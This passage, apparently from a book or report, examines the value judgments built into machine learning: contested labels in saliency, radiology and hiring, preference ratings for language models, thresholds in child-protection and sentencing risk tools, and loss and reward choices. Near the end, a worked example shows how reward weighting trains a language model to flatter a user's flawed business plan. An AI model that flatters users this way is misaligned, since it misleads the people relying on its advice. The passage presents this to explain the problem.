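Some of this disagreement is about facts. A trial could test whether earlier visits keep such patients out of hospital. But the doctors and nurses may also disagree about how much a health service should do before someone becomes seriously ill, and no trial would settle that.

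### Agreement by selection

Labels can look uncontroversial because their makers left out the cases people disagreed about. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes how this happened in saliency detection, the attempt to predict which parts of a picture catch the eye. Such predictions help software crop photographs or fit them onto small screens. The first researchers in the field struggled to test their programs on ordinary photographs because viewers disagreed about what stood out.

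In 2007 another team avoided the problem by filtering its pictures. It collected 130,099 and kept the 20,840 that it judged to contain only one salient object. Three people drew a rectangle round that object in each picture, and the team kept the picture only if the three rectangles had at least 80 percent of their pixels in common. That left about 13,000 pictures. Nine more people then labelled 5,000 of those. Their rectangles matched well, which is unsurprising because the team had twice removed pictures likely to cause disagreement. The team put its labels online, and researchers competed for years to match them.

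Jaton spent two years in a European computer science laboratory, from November 2013, and recorded the weekly meetings of three young researchers. They already doubted the standard labels at the first meeting. People's own photographs are cluttered and full of faces, while the existing collections mostly showed one or two objects. The researchers wanted a program that could rank several faces and objects by importance, but doing so would not improve its score against the existing labels.

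The researchers therefore made their own labels. They gathered 800 pictures, 632 of them with faces, and paid 30 crowd workers to draw rectangles around whatever caught their attention. They overlaid the rectangles to see how strongly the workers agreed about each area. They dropped the areas with less agreement, traced by hand the outlines of what remained, and gave each face or object a value based on the overlap. Unlike the 2007 labels, theirs could record that one face mattered more than another.

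The researchers knew they were making choices. They discussed leaving out a basketball photograph because recognising a famous player would make a viewer look at his face. They also considered which labels people would dispute. One of them called the location of a salient feature a "fuzzy decision", but thought nearly everyone would agree where a tree ends, so the team did not need a crowd to trace the edges.

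On the new labels, their program beat every published rival. A major conference rejected the paper in June 2014, and all three reviewers complained that the team had tested the program only on its own pictures. One of the researchers told Jaton that the other collections made no sense as a test, since most had no more than ten pictures with faces. Jaton adds that the program would have lost on them, because its rivals had been built for those labels. The reviewers had a point, since a program can easily do well on labels its own makers designed, but a test on the old labels would have measured how well the program performed a task the team had rejected. A year later the team submitted the same program and labels to a smaller conference, this time presenting the labels as the main contribution, and won a prize for the best short paper.

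The three researchers stopped treating the standard labels as facts before they had built their own program, about six years after other teams had started building programs on those labels. They wanted to build something that could not be shown to be good using the old labels, and so they noticed that somebody had chosen what counts as salient. But in the discussions that Jaton quotes, they do not ask whose attention should count. An app that cropped family photographs using the judgments of 30 paid strangers might well cut out a relative who matters to the family.

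### When people begin to doubt a label

A team's chances of noticing a problem depend on when it writes its labelling guidelines. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller and colleagues (2021) drew on interviews with 15 data scientists to study labelling by teams that rely on domain experts, and found three patterns. As Guerdan and colleagues summarise them, "principled" teams specify the guideline before labelling starts, "iterative" teams revise it as they go, and "improvisational" teams treat the whole exercise as open-ended.

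If the guideline is already final, an expert who says that a case fits none of the categories can seem not to have followed the instructions. A team that expects to revise its guideline can treat the same complaint as a reason to change the categories long before deployment. But labels made under the old rules may no longer match the new ones, and then someone has to pay for relabelling or accept a ground truth in which the same label can mean two different things.

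Buyers usually see only the finished labels, or a summary of them. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed a large American hospital's radiology department for 11 months in 2019 as it considered five diagnostic tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and did 22 interviews. The 23 managers in the study were radiologists, and most still diagnosed patients daily or weekly.

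The tools' reported performance looked impressive. The mammogram tool had an AU-ROC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than that of the radiologists it was compared with. At this stage, the managers asked about the ground truth, but mainly about who had supplied it. They trusted labels from experienced specialists more than labels from novices. The developers of a tool for sorting chest X-rays, for example, had used labels from four radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience.

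The managers then ran their own pilots, comparing each tool's output mainly with labels from the hospital's own experts, and all five tools disappointed them. The brain tumour tool, which was supposed to outline three regions of a tumour, marked half the scalp in one image. While looking for an explanation, the managers found that the people who read mammograms for the developers' study had deliberately worked without the patients' earlier images, which would count as malpractice in ordinary care. This was done so that the readers would have the same information as the software.

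The managers then looked at the labels they had made themselves. When they projected one of their tumour outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas in the middle and began describing quite different ways to draw it. One manager said that the label met the department's standard protocol, but that the protocol was perhaps not a good standard. The bone age tool, which estimates a child's skeletal maturity from a hand X-ray, had the same problem. "I have no idea how good we are," one of the managers said. Radiologists disagree about bone age, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day.

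The managers at this hospital stopped seeing the labels as facts after the developers had finished the tools but before the hospital had fully adopted any of them. They were in a good position to notice because they knew how the work was normally done and had to explain a disappointing result. But the poor results had other possible causes. Developers had built the brain tumour tool using clean research images, which are easier to read than everyday hospital scans. And if the hospital's own labels were doubtful, some of the tools' apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes.

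The hospital went ahead with three of the tools and left the two for breast cancer in doubt. It saw less to lose with tumour outlines and bone age because existing methods were weak. The chest tool moved X-rays it judged "abnormal" up the queue. The managers themselves reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients moved ahead. A patient with an enlarged heart and nothing else wrong would presumably now wait longer. The relabelling was a decision about whom to see first, even though it looked like a correction to the data.

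The recruiters described in *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) took longer to have doubts. Their multinational company, called MultiCo in the paper, received more than 10,000 applications a year for about 100 trainee jobs in Europe. It brought in a tool that measured applicants' traits through computer games and compared them with the traits of its "top performers". The human resources team identified 40 top performers by their appraisal scores, another case of reusing existing data as a proxy. The tool then gave each applicant a percentage match.

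Before the launch, the company ran a pilot that could have led it to question this label. In the pilot, the managers who interviewed applicants tended to prefer extraverts, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The recruiters treated the label as the truth and concluded that the interviewers were biased. They may have been right, but the same result could also mean that the appraisal scores missed something the interviewers valued, or that 40 people were too few to define success in a company of almost 200,000.

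Van den Broek and colleagues observed the company for 726 hours between October 2018 and April 2019, after the tool had gone live. Managers had started to object. A sales manager was furious that an intern who had done well in the job could not be hired because his match score was only 30 percent. Others worried that the company would end up "cloning people". The recruiters found that one applicant who had got past the algorithm and received an offer would have failed the current cut-off. In spring 2019 they learned that human assessors had turned down applicants with match scores of 92 percent. When a human resources manager asked whether the tool worked at all, the manager in charge of it asked whether the human assessment worked.

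People stopped deferring to the label only after the tool was deployed and already rejecting applicants. Even then, in the arguments that van den Broek and colleagues report, people dispute the tool and the assessors but never ask whether a high appraisal score is the right definition of a good employee. The hospital's managers had made labels themselves and could put one on a screen and argue about it, whereas MultiCo's recruiters had taken theirs from a personnel system, where it already looked like a measurement.

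*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), a later paper by the same researchers, covers two years of work on a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers first tried to keep recruitment experts out of the system, on the theory that the data would reveal what the experts could not. After going back and forth between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, they combined it with machine learning. Working closely with the technology had led people to reflect on how they knew what they knew. Developers can therefore recover from leaving experts out, though here it took a long period of building and rebuilding.

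### Is disagreement noise?

Voting works well when a question has a definite answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If each of five reviewers has an 80 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. Many mistakes are independent in this way. Plank (2022) argues that variation in labels is information, but also lists lapses of attention among its causes and says they are not negligible.

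The calculation is wrong when people make the same mistakes. If the three doctors in the earlier example share an assumption from their training, they will always vote the same way, and the majority will be right only 80 percent of the time, no better than one doctor, however many doctors vote.

Some labels also have no correct answer. Plank's other causes include differences in culture and social background, which matter when annotators judge whether a message is hateful. Two people may both understand a joke about their religion and still disagree about whether it is hateful. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven computing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They go further, arguing that the usual idea of ground truth rests on a fallacy because it treats human disagreement as a technical fault rather than an important signal about society.

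That goes too far as a general rule. A mammogram reader who says "benign" when a biopsy later finds cancer has made an error, and recording it as a perspective does not help the patient. When one radiologist gives the same child two different bone ages, it is hard to see what value is in dispute. But removing all disagreement before training would have erased the nurses' view in the earlier example without anyone finding out what it was.

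A team can often tell whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or because of different values. It can show annotators the same case twice without telling them, to see how often they contradict themselves. It can also give people who disagree the missing facts and let them talk. If they still disagree, and the split follows their profession or background, adding annotators will not reveal a correct answer, and the team has to choose one. These checks require the team to store each individual label and some record of who gave it, not only the winning label.

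Even if the disagreement between labellers is kept, someone still has to decide whether a nurse visits a patient. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues propose treating the task of combining conflicting labels as a voting problem. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, which offers criteria for judging whether a voting rule is fair. They also point out that people who never label anything may have legitimate views about which labels to use and whom to trust to assign them. For avoidable admissions, patients would be an example. Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework and do not test it on a real labelling project.

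### Preference labels for language models

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale, because most requests have no single correct answer. In a common method, a rater sees two or more replies to the same request and says which is better. The developer then trains the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. The rater might have to choose between a blunt reply and a tactful one, or between one that helps with a risky request and one that declines.

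The developer normally writes the guideline for these choices. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the process in unusual detail. The company hired about 40 contractors and chose them partly by how closely their ratings matched those of its own researchers. This made the labels more consistent, but people who disagreed with the researchers were less likely to become raters.

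The researchers also had to decide what raters should do when a helpful answer might be harmful. For the training data, they asked raters to put helpfulness first, because the alternative required difficult design decisions that they left for later. For the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. Raters could therefore correctly prefer a reply when labeling training data and correctly reject the same reply in the evaluation, because the instructions had changed.

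In 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, a long statement of how its models should behave, and said it intended to use it as a guideline for researchers and raters. Publishing a guideline lets outsiders argue with it, but the company still writes it. Bachmann and colleagues observed in 2026 that a small number of people still make most of the important design decisions in AI development. Developers also use language models as raters. These models apply a guideline quickly and cheaply, but because a thousand ratings from one model don't represent the opinions of a thousand people, close agreement among them is weak evidence that people would agree.

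The InstructGPT researchers did notice disagreement among their raters, who agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In the paper's limitations section, they wrote that following the average rater may be undesirable, and that for text affecting a minority group, it might be better to give more weight to raters from that group. By then OpenAI had made the models the default on its service for developers. The researchers also wrote that, to save money, they had collected only one contractor's rating for most comparisons, so nobody could tell which of those labels other raters would have disputed.

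## Setting thresholds and score bands in risk tools

Once a model trained on a team's labels can score new cases, somebody has to set the threshold for acting on those scores. Some tools have one threshold, but designers have to set several if the tool sorts scores into bands such as "low", "medium" and "high".

### From the cost of mistakes to a threshold

A short calculation converts a judgment about the two kinds of mistake into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a case warrants action, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. "Cost" covers any kind of harm, not just money. Acting will turn out to be a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when

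(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.10.

Suppose a child protection office receives reports about 1,000 children. A model estimates a 40 percent risk of serious harm for 100 of them, 15 percent for 300 and 3 percent for 600. If those estimates are right, about 103 of the children will be seriously harmed unless someone steps in.

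| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Families investigated | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as bad | 0.25 | 100 | 60 | 63 |
| 9 times as bad | 0.10 | 400 | 315 | 18 |

Both rows use the same model and the same reports, and differ only in how they treat the 300 children in the middle group. Investigating those families avoids 45 misses and adds 255 false alarms, or about 5.7 needless investigations for every child the office would otherwise have missed. Better data might sort the 300 more finely, but it can't show how many needless investigations are worth accepting to avoid missing one child. Choosing that ratio is the value judgment, and it puts a number on what Rudner called the seriousness of a mistake.

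The formula also works in reverse. A threshold of *t* makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, so a team that keeps its software's default of 0.5 is treating the two as equally bad. In this example, the default would lead the office to investigate nobody and miss all 103 children. Yet it would also produce the fewest mistakes, 103 compared with 123 at a threshold of 0.25 and 333 at 0.10.

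The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, that all misses are equally bad, that all false alarms are equally bad, and that an investigation prevents the harm. It also assumes enough staff to investigate every flagged case, so an office that can do only 100 investigations can't use a threshold of 0.10. These assumptions rarely all hold in real agencies, but the formula still shows what someone would have to believe to defend a given threshold.

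### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in child protection since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, such as truancy or a parent's drug use, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate. To help them decide, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates a risk score for each child in a report from county records, such as those on jail, juvenile probation and mental health care.

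A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), published by the county's Department of Human Services, describes the team's choices in detail. Version 1 predicted the probability that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the probability that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. The developers converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about 5 percent of children at each score.

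A score of 20 therefore means that a child is among the riskiest 5 percent. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023), an audit published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that fewer than half of the children with this top score go on to enter care. To weigh the two possible mistakes as Jeffrey proposed, a screener would need the probability of removal, which the score does not provide.

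Screeners also saw only one number for each report, the highest score of any child in the household. Gerchick and colleagues imagine three children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the screener sees only the 18. Larger families are more likely to get high scores under this rule. If each child has a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores are independent, a family of three children has a 39 percent chance. Siblings share parents and records, so the real increase is smaller. The county had a reason to look beyond the alleged victim, since it already required screeners to assess every child in a report, but they could have done that with a separate score for each child.

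The county then set a threshold above which it would investigate by default. The Version 1 threshold was meant to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from abuse or neglect, because these cases were the county leaders' top priority. The resulting "mandatory" group included 24 percent of reports and 60 of the 123 fatal or near-fatal cases. That aim alone cannot determine a threshold, because investigating every report would capture all 123 cases. Somebody must have decided that about a quarter of reports was enough, but the developers did not explain why.

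The developers' figures allow a rough guess at the ratio behind the threshold. About 22 percent of the mandatory group entered care within two years, compared with 9 percent of the "high" band below it. If families near the threshold had a risk between those figures, the county was treating a miss as roughly 3.5 to 10 times as bad as a needless investigation. Parents, judges and social workers might well disagree about where in that range the county should be, but they can't easily object because nobody has stated the ratio.

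Version 2 replaced Version 1 at the end of 2018. It put a report in the high-risk group if any child scored 18 or more and the report included a child aged 16 or younger. Investigation was again the default, and a supervisor had to give written reasons to override it. The age condition was uncertain. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) defined it as "16 years or younger", but the message on the screeners' screens read "Under Age 16". A family whose youngest child was 16 met only the first definition.

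The opposite default, closing a report without investigation, was much narrower. At first, the county recommended this only if every score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, which covered 4 percent of reports. It later extended the recommendation to scores of 12 or lower and children of 7 or older. Supervisors also used their power to override the tool, and under Version 1 the county investigated only 61 percent of the "mandatory" group, according to its own *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

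Another pair of cut-offs determined which facts about a family the model would use. The developers of Version 1 started with more than 800 variables and discarded those with a t-ratio below 1.6. (A t-ratio compares the size of an estimated effect with its uncertainty, and a value of about 2 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level.) They then re-estimated the model on 50 random samples and kept the variables with t-ratios above 2.2, which left 112. In footnotes, the developers called both cut-offs "rather arbitrary" and said they had chosen them after trying higher and lower values. Gerchick and colleagues object that such a cut-off could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis or history of claiming benefits affected the family's chance of being investigated.

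Version 2 used LASSO, a method that automatically discards weak predictors, but the developers still had to choose how strict it should be. They followed a common statistical convention and took the strictest setting that kept accuracy within one standard error of the best result.

The developers recognised some of their choices as value judgments. They described the level of risk that justifies action as "admittedly normative", and they openly weighed whether to use race as a predictor. Including race slightly improved predictions of foster care, but raised the Black share of the mandatory group from 51 to 56 percent. The model identified the same number of fatal and near-fatal cases either way. They recommended leaving race out. In STIR's terms, they had reached the deliberative stage on race. They knew that the cut-offs for variables were arbitrary, but discussed them only as a statistical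 matter.

### What the ethical review covered

The county made a real effort to find ethical problems before launch. It held six meetings about the project and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to three of them. It also commissioned an ethical analysis from two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. The county calls this analysis independent, but both belonged to the consortium that had won the contract to develop the tool.

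In their *Ethical Analysis* (2017), Dare and Gambrill considered consent, stigma, racial disparities, staff training and the use of information about relatives. Their main argument was that screeners were already making these decisions, with errors and biases of their own, so the tool had to be judged against existing practice rather than perfection. Dare and Gambrill concluded that the tool was ethically appropriate, and found it hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument.

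The comparison with existing practice is a good argument for using some model, but accuracy cannot determine where to put the threshold. As in the example of the 1,000 reports, the fewest mistakes may occur at a threshold where nobody is investigated. Dare and Gambrill noted that a higher threshold would reduce false positives but have its own drawbacks, though they did not examine any particular threshold. They described the highest-score rule without considering how it would affect large families, and they did not discuss the cut-offs for selecting variables. They worked from papers written in early 2016, so some of these details may not have been final.

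Their treatment of race also relied on a judgment about harm. They accepted that Black families' records might overstate the risk to their children, much as arrest records can overstate criminality in predictive policing. They thought this mattered less in Allegheny County because a high score would lead to a closer look and an offer of help, not to punishment. In the formula's terms, they were assuming that a false positive does little harm. The developers were less sure, and wrote that an investigation can harm a family as well as help it. Anyone who thinks the harm is serious should want a higher threshold.

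One of the reviewers' observations concerned an age cut-off in the county's policy rather than in the model. The county had required staff to visit the home before closing a report about a child under seven, and the developers' research suggested that these visits reduced racial disparities. When the tool launched, the county lowered the cut-off from seven to four and encouraged staff to make more visits at their own discretion. Stanford University researchers hired by the county to evaluate the tool later found that, among children whose reports the county had closed without investigation, those aged four to six had become slightly more likely to be reported again.

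### The audit and the evaluations

Gerchick and colleagues obtained the county's training data, the model's weights and three months of live data from 2021. They used these to work out how the tool would have treated families if the county had made different design choices.

When they scored children one at a time, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. When they applied the county's household rule with its age conditions, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households came out as high risk. Following the county's definition, they counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone in the report as Black. Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

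They also retrained the model without juvenile probation data. About 27 percent of reports on Black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 percent of reports on other households. Leaving out this data lowered the model's AU-ROC only from 0.739 to 0.737. The results were almost the same when they left out variables that mark a family permanently, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail. Since the models were almost equally accurate, the county could have decided on other grounds whether an old jail record should count against a parent. But among reports naming five or more people, removing the permanent markers narrowed the racial gap in high-risk labels only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

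The audit doesn't show what screeners do after the tool labels a family, but the county's evaluations compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. In *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county summarises a second study by the Stanford team. The gap between Black and White children in the rate of investigation shrank by 32 percent, which was not statistically significant. The gap in how often an investigation led the county to open a case shrank by 92 percent, which was significant. The tool may not account for all of the change, because the county changed other policies over the same period and the later data include the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

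Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) also found that the tool reduced racial disparities in both screening decisions and removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child protection algorithm, found that giving workers access to the scores narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children, though the size of the effect is uncertain. But Logan Stapleton, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the county's statements about accuracy and disparity were misleading. Families can't check for themselves because the county doesn't let them see their scores.

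The audit and the evaluations can both be right. Screeners may have investigated Black families even more disproportionately without a score than with one. In that case, the evaluations support introducing the tool, while the audit supports designing it differently. The ethical review compared the tool with existing practice, but not with other tools the county could have built from the same data.

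The county also changed what the tool predicts, based on experience with it. Screeners often did not think that cases with high scores for the risk of another report were worth investigating. Some of these children were caught up in custody disputes, in which people call repeatedly about the same issue. The first report to the county was also the most racially skewed step in the process, so predicting further reports tended to give Black children higher scores. Version 2 therefore predicted only court-ordered removal from home. This value question was discovered about two years after deployment, partly because the people using the scores found them unconvincing.

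The county was using a third version by 2023. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), it said that the versions after the first predict only removal. But its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates how likely a child is to experience "harm within two years", without giving a version number or defining harm. If the target is still removal, the county is describing a proxy for harm as though it were harm itself. The two can differ because harm can go unnoticed by the courts, which can also remove children who would have been safe at home.

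### Risk bands at sentencing

American courts use similar tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) examines the choices developers make when they build these tools, including how to define "reoffending", which varies between tools.

| Tool | Where the data came from | What counts as reoffending | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
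| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Two Canadian studies | Any new criminal charge for a violent offence | 5 |
| Ohio Risk Assessment System | 14 of Ohio's 88 counties | Arrest for a new crime | 1 |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing tool (in development in 2017) | 4 of Pennsylvania's 67 counties | New arrest, or return to prison for breaking the terms of release | 3 |
| COMPAS, a commercial tool | 30,000 court reports and probation intake cases | Any new arrest | About 2 |

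An arrest may count even if prosecutors never bring a charge. Edward Latessa, who led the Ohio team, chose arrests largely because waiting for convictions would have required a longer study, but also because arrests relate to public safety. Eaglin found no explanation for the same choice in the documents on COMPAS or the Pennsylvania tool. Eaglin also found no sign that developers had consulted state law on what judges may consider at sentencing.

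The last step is to convert probabilities into bands. Suppose a defendant has a 10 percent chance of arrest for a nonviolent act within a year. Eaglin explains that the tool may label this person low, medium or high risk, depending on where its developers put the cut-offs. A judge who reads "high risk" can't see how much risk the developers thought society should tolerate, whereas anyone can read a mandatory sentencing statute and see what triggers the sentence.

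Courts may also use one band for several decisions, including whether to send someone to prison, for how long, and what conditions to attach to probation. Sending a person to prison needlessly is far worse than needlessly requiring a few extra meetings with a probation officer. The cost formula therefore gives these two decisions different thresholds, so a single "high risk" label cannot suit both.

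Eaglin relied mainly on published documents and research, so the developers may have debated some of these questions in private. Even so, a judge who wanted to know why a cut-off was at a particular score would have had little information.

### COMPAS and the choice of a fairness measure

COMPAS became the most famous of these tools in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of its scores in Broward County, Florida. The journalists checked which defendants were arrested again within two years, and counted a "medium" or "high" score as a prediction of a new arrest. Among those not arrested again, 45 percent of Black defendants but only 23 percent of White defendants had medium or high scores. Among those arrested again, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of White defendants had low scores.

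Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Among those with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants were arrested again. Both sides had correct figures but used different measures of fairness, and simple arithmetic shows why a tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Let *p* now be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

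In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* reoffenders. For each of them, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Dividing the total number of false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 0.47. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 140 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is 0.20. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the other two measures are the same for both groups.

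The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship soon after the dispute began. At least one of the three measures must differ between the groups unless the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. The table shows what would have to change in the first group for it to match the second on any two measures.

| | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group (base rate 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
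| First group (base rate 0.5), matching PPV and FNR | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| First group, matching PPV and FPR | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| First group, matching FNR and FPR | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The third row protects people in the first group who will not reoffend, but the tool now misses 70 percent of those who will. In the last row, the same label means a 78 percent chance of reoffending in one group and 60 percent in the other. That row also requires a model that predicts the first group's behaviour better, which the developers may not be able to build.

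There is a serious argument for accepting unequal false positive rates. If the harm of a false alarm is the same for everyone, and the harm of a miss is too, the cost formula gives everyone the same threshold. Groups with different base rates will then usually have different error rates. To equalise them, a court would probably have to use a separate threshold for each race, which would mean treating people with the same risk differently.

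But the argument assumes that the risk estimates are right, and COMPAS estimates the risk of arrest. If part of the difference in base rates comes from uneven policing, the problem that Passi and Barocas describe, the scores will overstate how many crimes Black defendants will commit. People whom COMPAS wrongly flags may also care little that the label was equally reliable on average if their group bears far more of the mistakes.

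Equal predictive value can look like a technical test that a tool either passes or fails. ProPublica's journalists audited COMPAS with a different test, which it failed. Chouldechova and others then showed that a tool generally cannot pass both, so anyone defending or attacking COMPAS had to say which mistakes mattered more and who should bear them. The audit made the choice of metric an openly disputed value question, but courts had already been using the scores for years.

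Developers of later tools still have to choose a measure. For Version 2 of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues looked for similar accuracy across races, and reported an AU-ROC of 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for others. They also checked the scores against hospital records, where the gap was wider. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury after a report were 41 percent higher for high-risk Black children than for other Black children, and 89 percent higher for high-risk non-Black children than for other non-Black children. AU-ROC does not depend on the threshold, so it could not show which families would face needless investigations once the county set the threshold at 18.

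## Choosing loss functions, metrics and reward signals

A metric is a number people use to judge a finished model and compare it with others. One example is AU-ROC, which Vaithianathan and colleagues reported for each race. A loss function scores the model in a similar way during training. Some systems learn from a reward signal instead, which is a score that training increases. Each of these formulas combines many different mistakes into one number, so whoever picks the formula decides which mistakes the model will make to avoid others.

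### An essay scorer that gave no top marks

One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed directed a team at a large education company. The team built a tool that schools throughout the country used to score essays from 1 to 6. To judge its models, the team adopted the most prominent metric in the research literature, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures how far two sets of scores agree beyond what chance would produce:

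κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays that human graders scored *i* and the model scored *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because it squares the gap between the scores, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.

The model that did best on this metric gave out twos, threes, fours and fives, but almost never a six. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a perfect score.

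A short calculation shows how an accurate model can deny everyone top marks. Suppose an essay has a 40 percent chance of deserving a 6, a 35 percent chance of deserving a 5 and a 25 percent chance of deserving a 4. The expected squared error of giving it a 5 is

0.40 × 1² + 0.35 × 0² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.65,

while the expected squared error of giving it a 6 is

0.40 × 0² + 0.35 × 1² + 0.25 × 2² = 1.35.

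Suppose an essay has a 40 percent chance of deserving a 6, its likeliest score, and a 35 percent chance of deserving a 5. A model trained on squared error should still give it a 5 if that is closest to the average of the possible scores. If the team counts only exact matches, the model should give it a 6. Across 100 such essays, giving a 6 would be wrong about 60 times and giving a 5 about 65 times, but the 5s would have a lower total squared error.

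| Score given to all 100 essays | Exactly right | One point out | Two points out | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 6 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 135 |

Squared error makes large misses rare by moving doubtful scores towards the middle. A 6 is the top score, so a model that gives one can only err by being too generous. If the chances of a 5 and a 4 stay in the same proportion to each other, a 6 has to be about 65 percent likely before giving it minimises squared error, compared with about 37 percent when only exact matches count. Kappa uses the same squared penalty but is a little more complicated, because its denominator depends on how often the model gives each score. The formula did no obvious harm in the handwriting network that Sterkenburg described, but in an essay scorer it takes top marks away from the best writers.

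Which row of the table is better depends on what the scores are for. A student practising for an exam probably loses more if no effort can raise their score past a certain point than if they get a 6 they didn't deserve. But if a university used the scores to choose applicants, giving a 6 to an essay that deserved a 4 could deprive someone else of a place.

The team switched to a metric that weighed accuracy against leaving some chance of a perfect score. The director had noticed the problem by looking at the model's scores and how students responded to them. The problem didn't show up in kappa, which was higher for this model than for the alternatives. The team also routinely printed out individual essays and asked employees who had been teachers why a grader had given a particular score.

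### Combining several goals in one score

Developers often want a system to do well on several things at once, so they score each one, weight the scores and add them up. For example, when a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. Reply A explains the flaw, and scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for user approval. Reply B praises the plan and mentions the flaw in passing, and scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and helpfulness has weight 1 − *w*, the total rewards are

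A: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

B: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

A and B score equally when *w* is 0.375. At a weight of 0.35, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.64, so training pushes the model towards candour. At 0.40, B leads by the same margin, and training pushes the model towards flattery. An engineer who moves the weight between these values may think of it as a minor adjustment.

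### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook ranks the posts in each user's news feed with a weighted score built from thousands of signals. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal company documents to reconstruct how some of the weights changed. In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the "like": love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The next year, worried that people were posting and talking to each other less, the company made each reaction count as much as five likes. It reasoned that a reaction took an extra step, so the post had probably made a stronger impression.

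Suppose one post has 100 likes, another has 30 angry reactions, and no other signal affects their ranking. If each angry reaction counts as much as 5 likes, the second post ranks higher, by 150 to 100. Facebook cut the weight to 4 in 2018, which would still put the second post ahead by 120 to 100. The order changes only when the weight falls below about 3.3.

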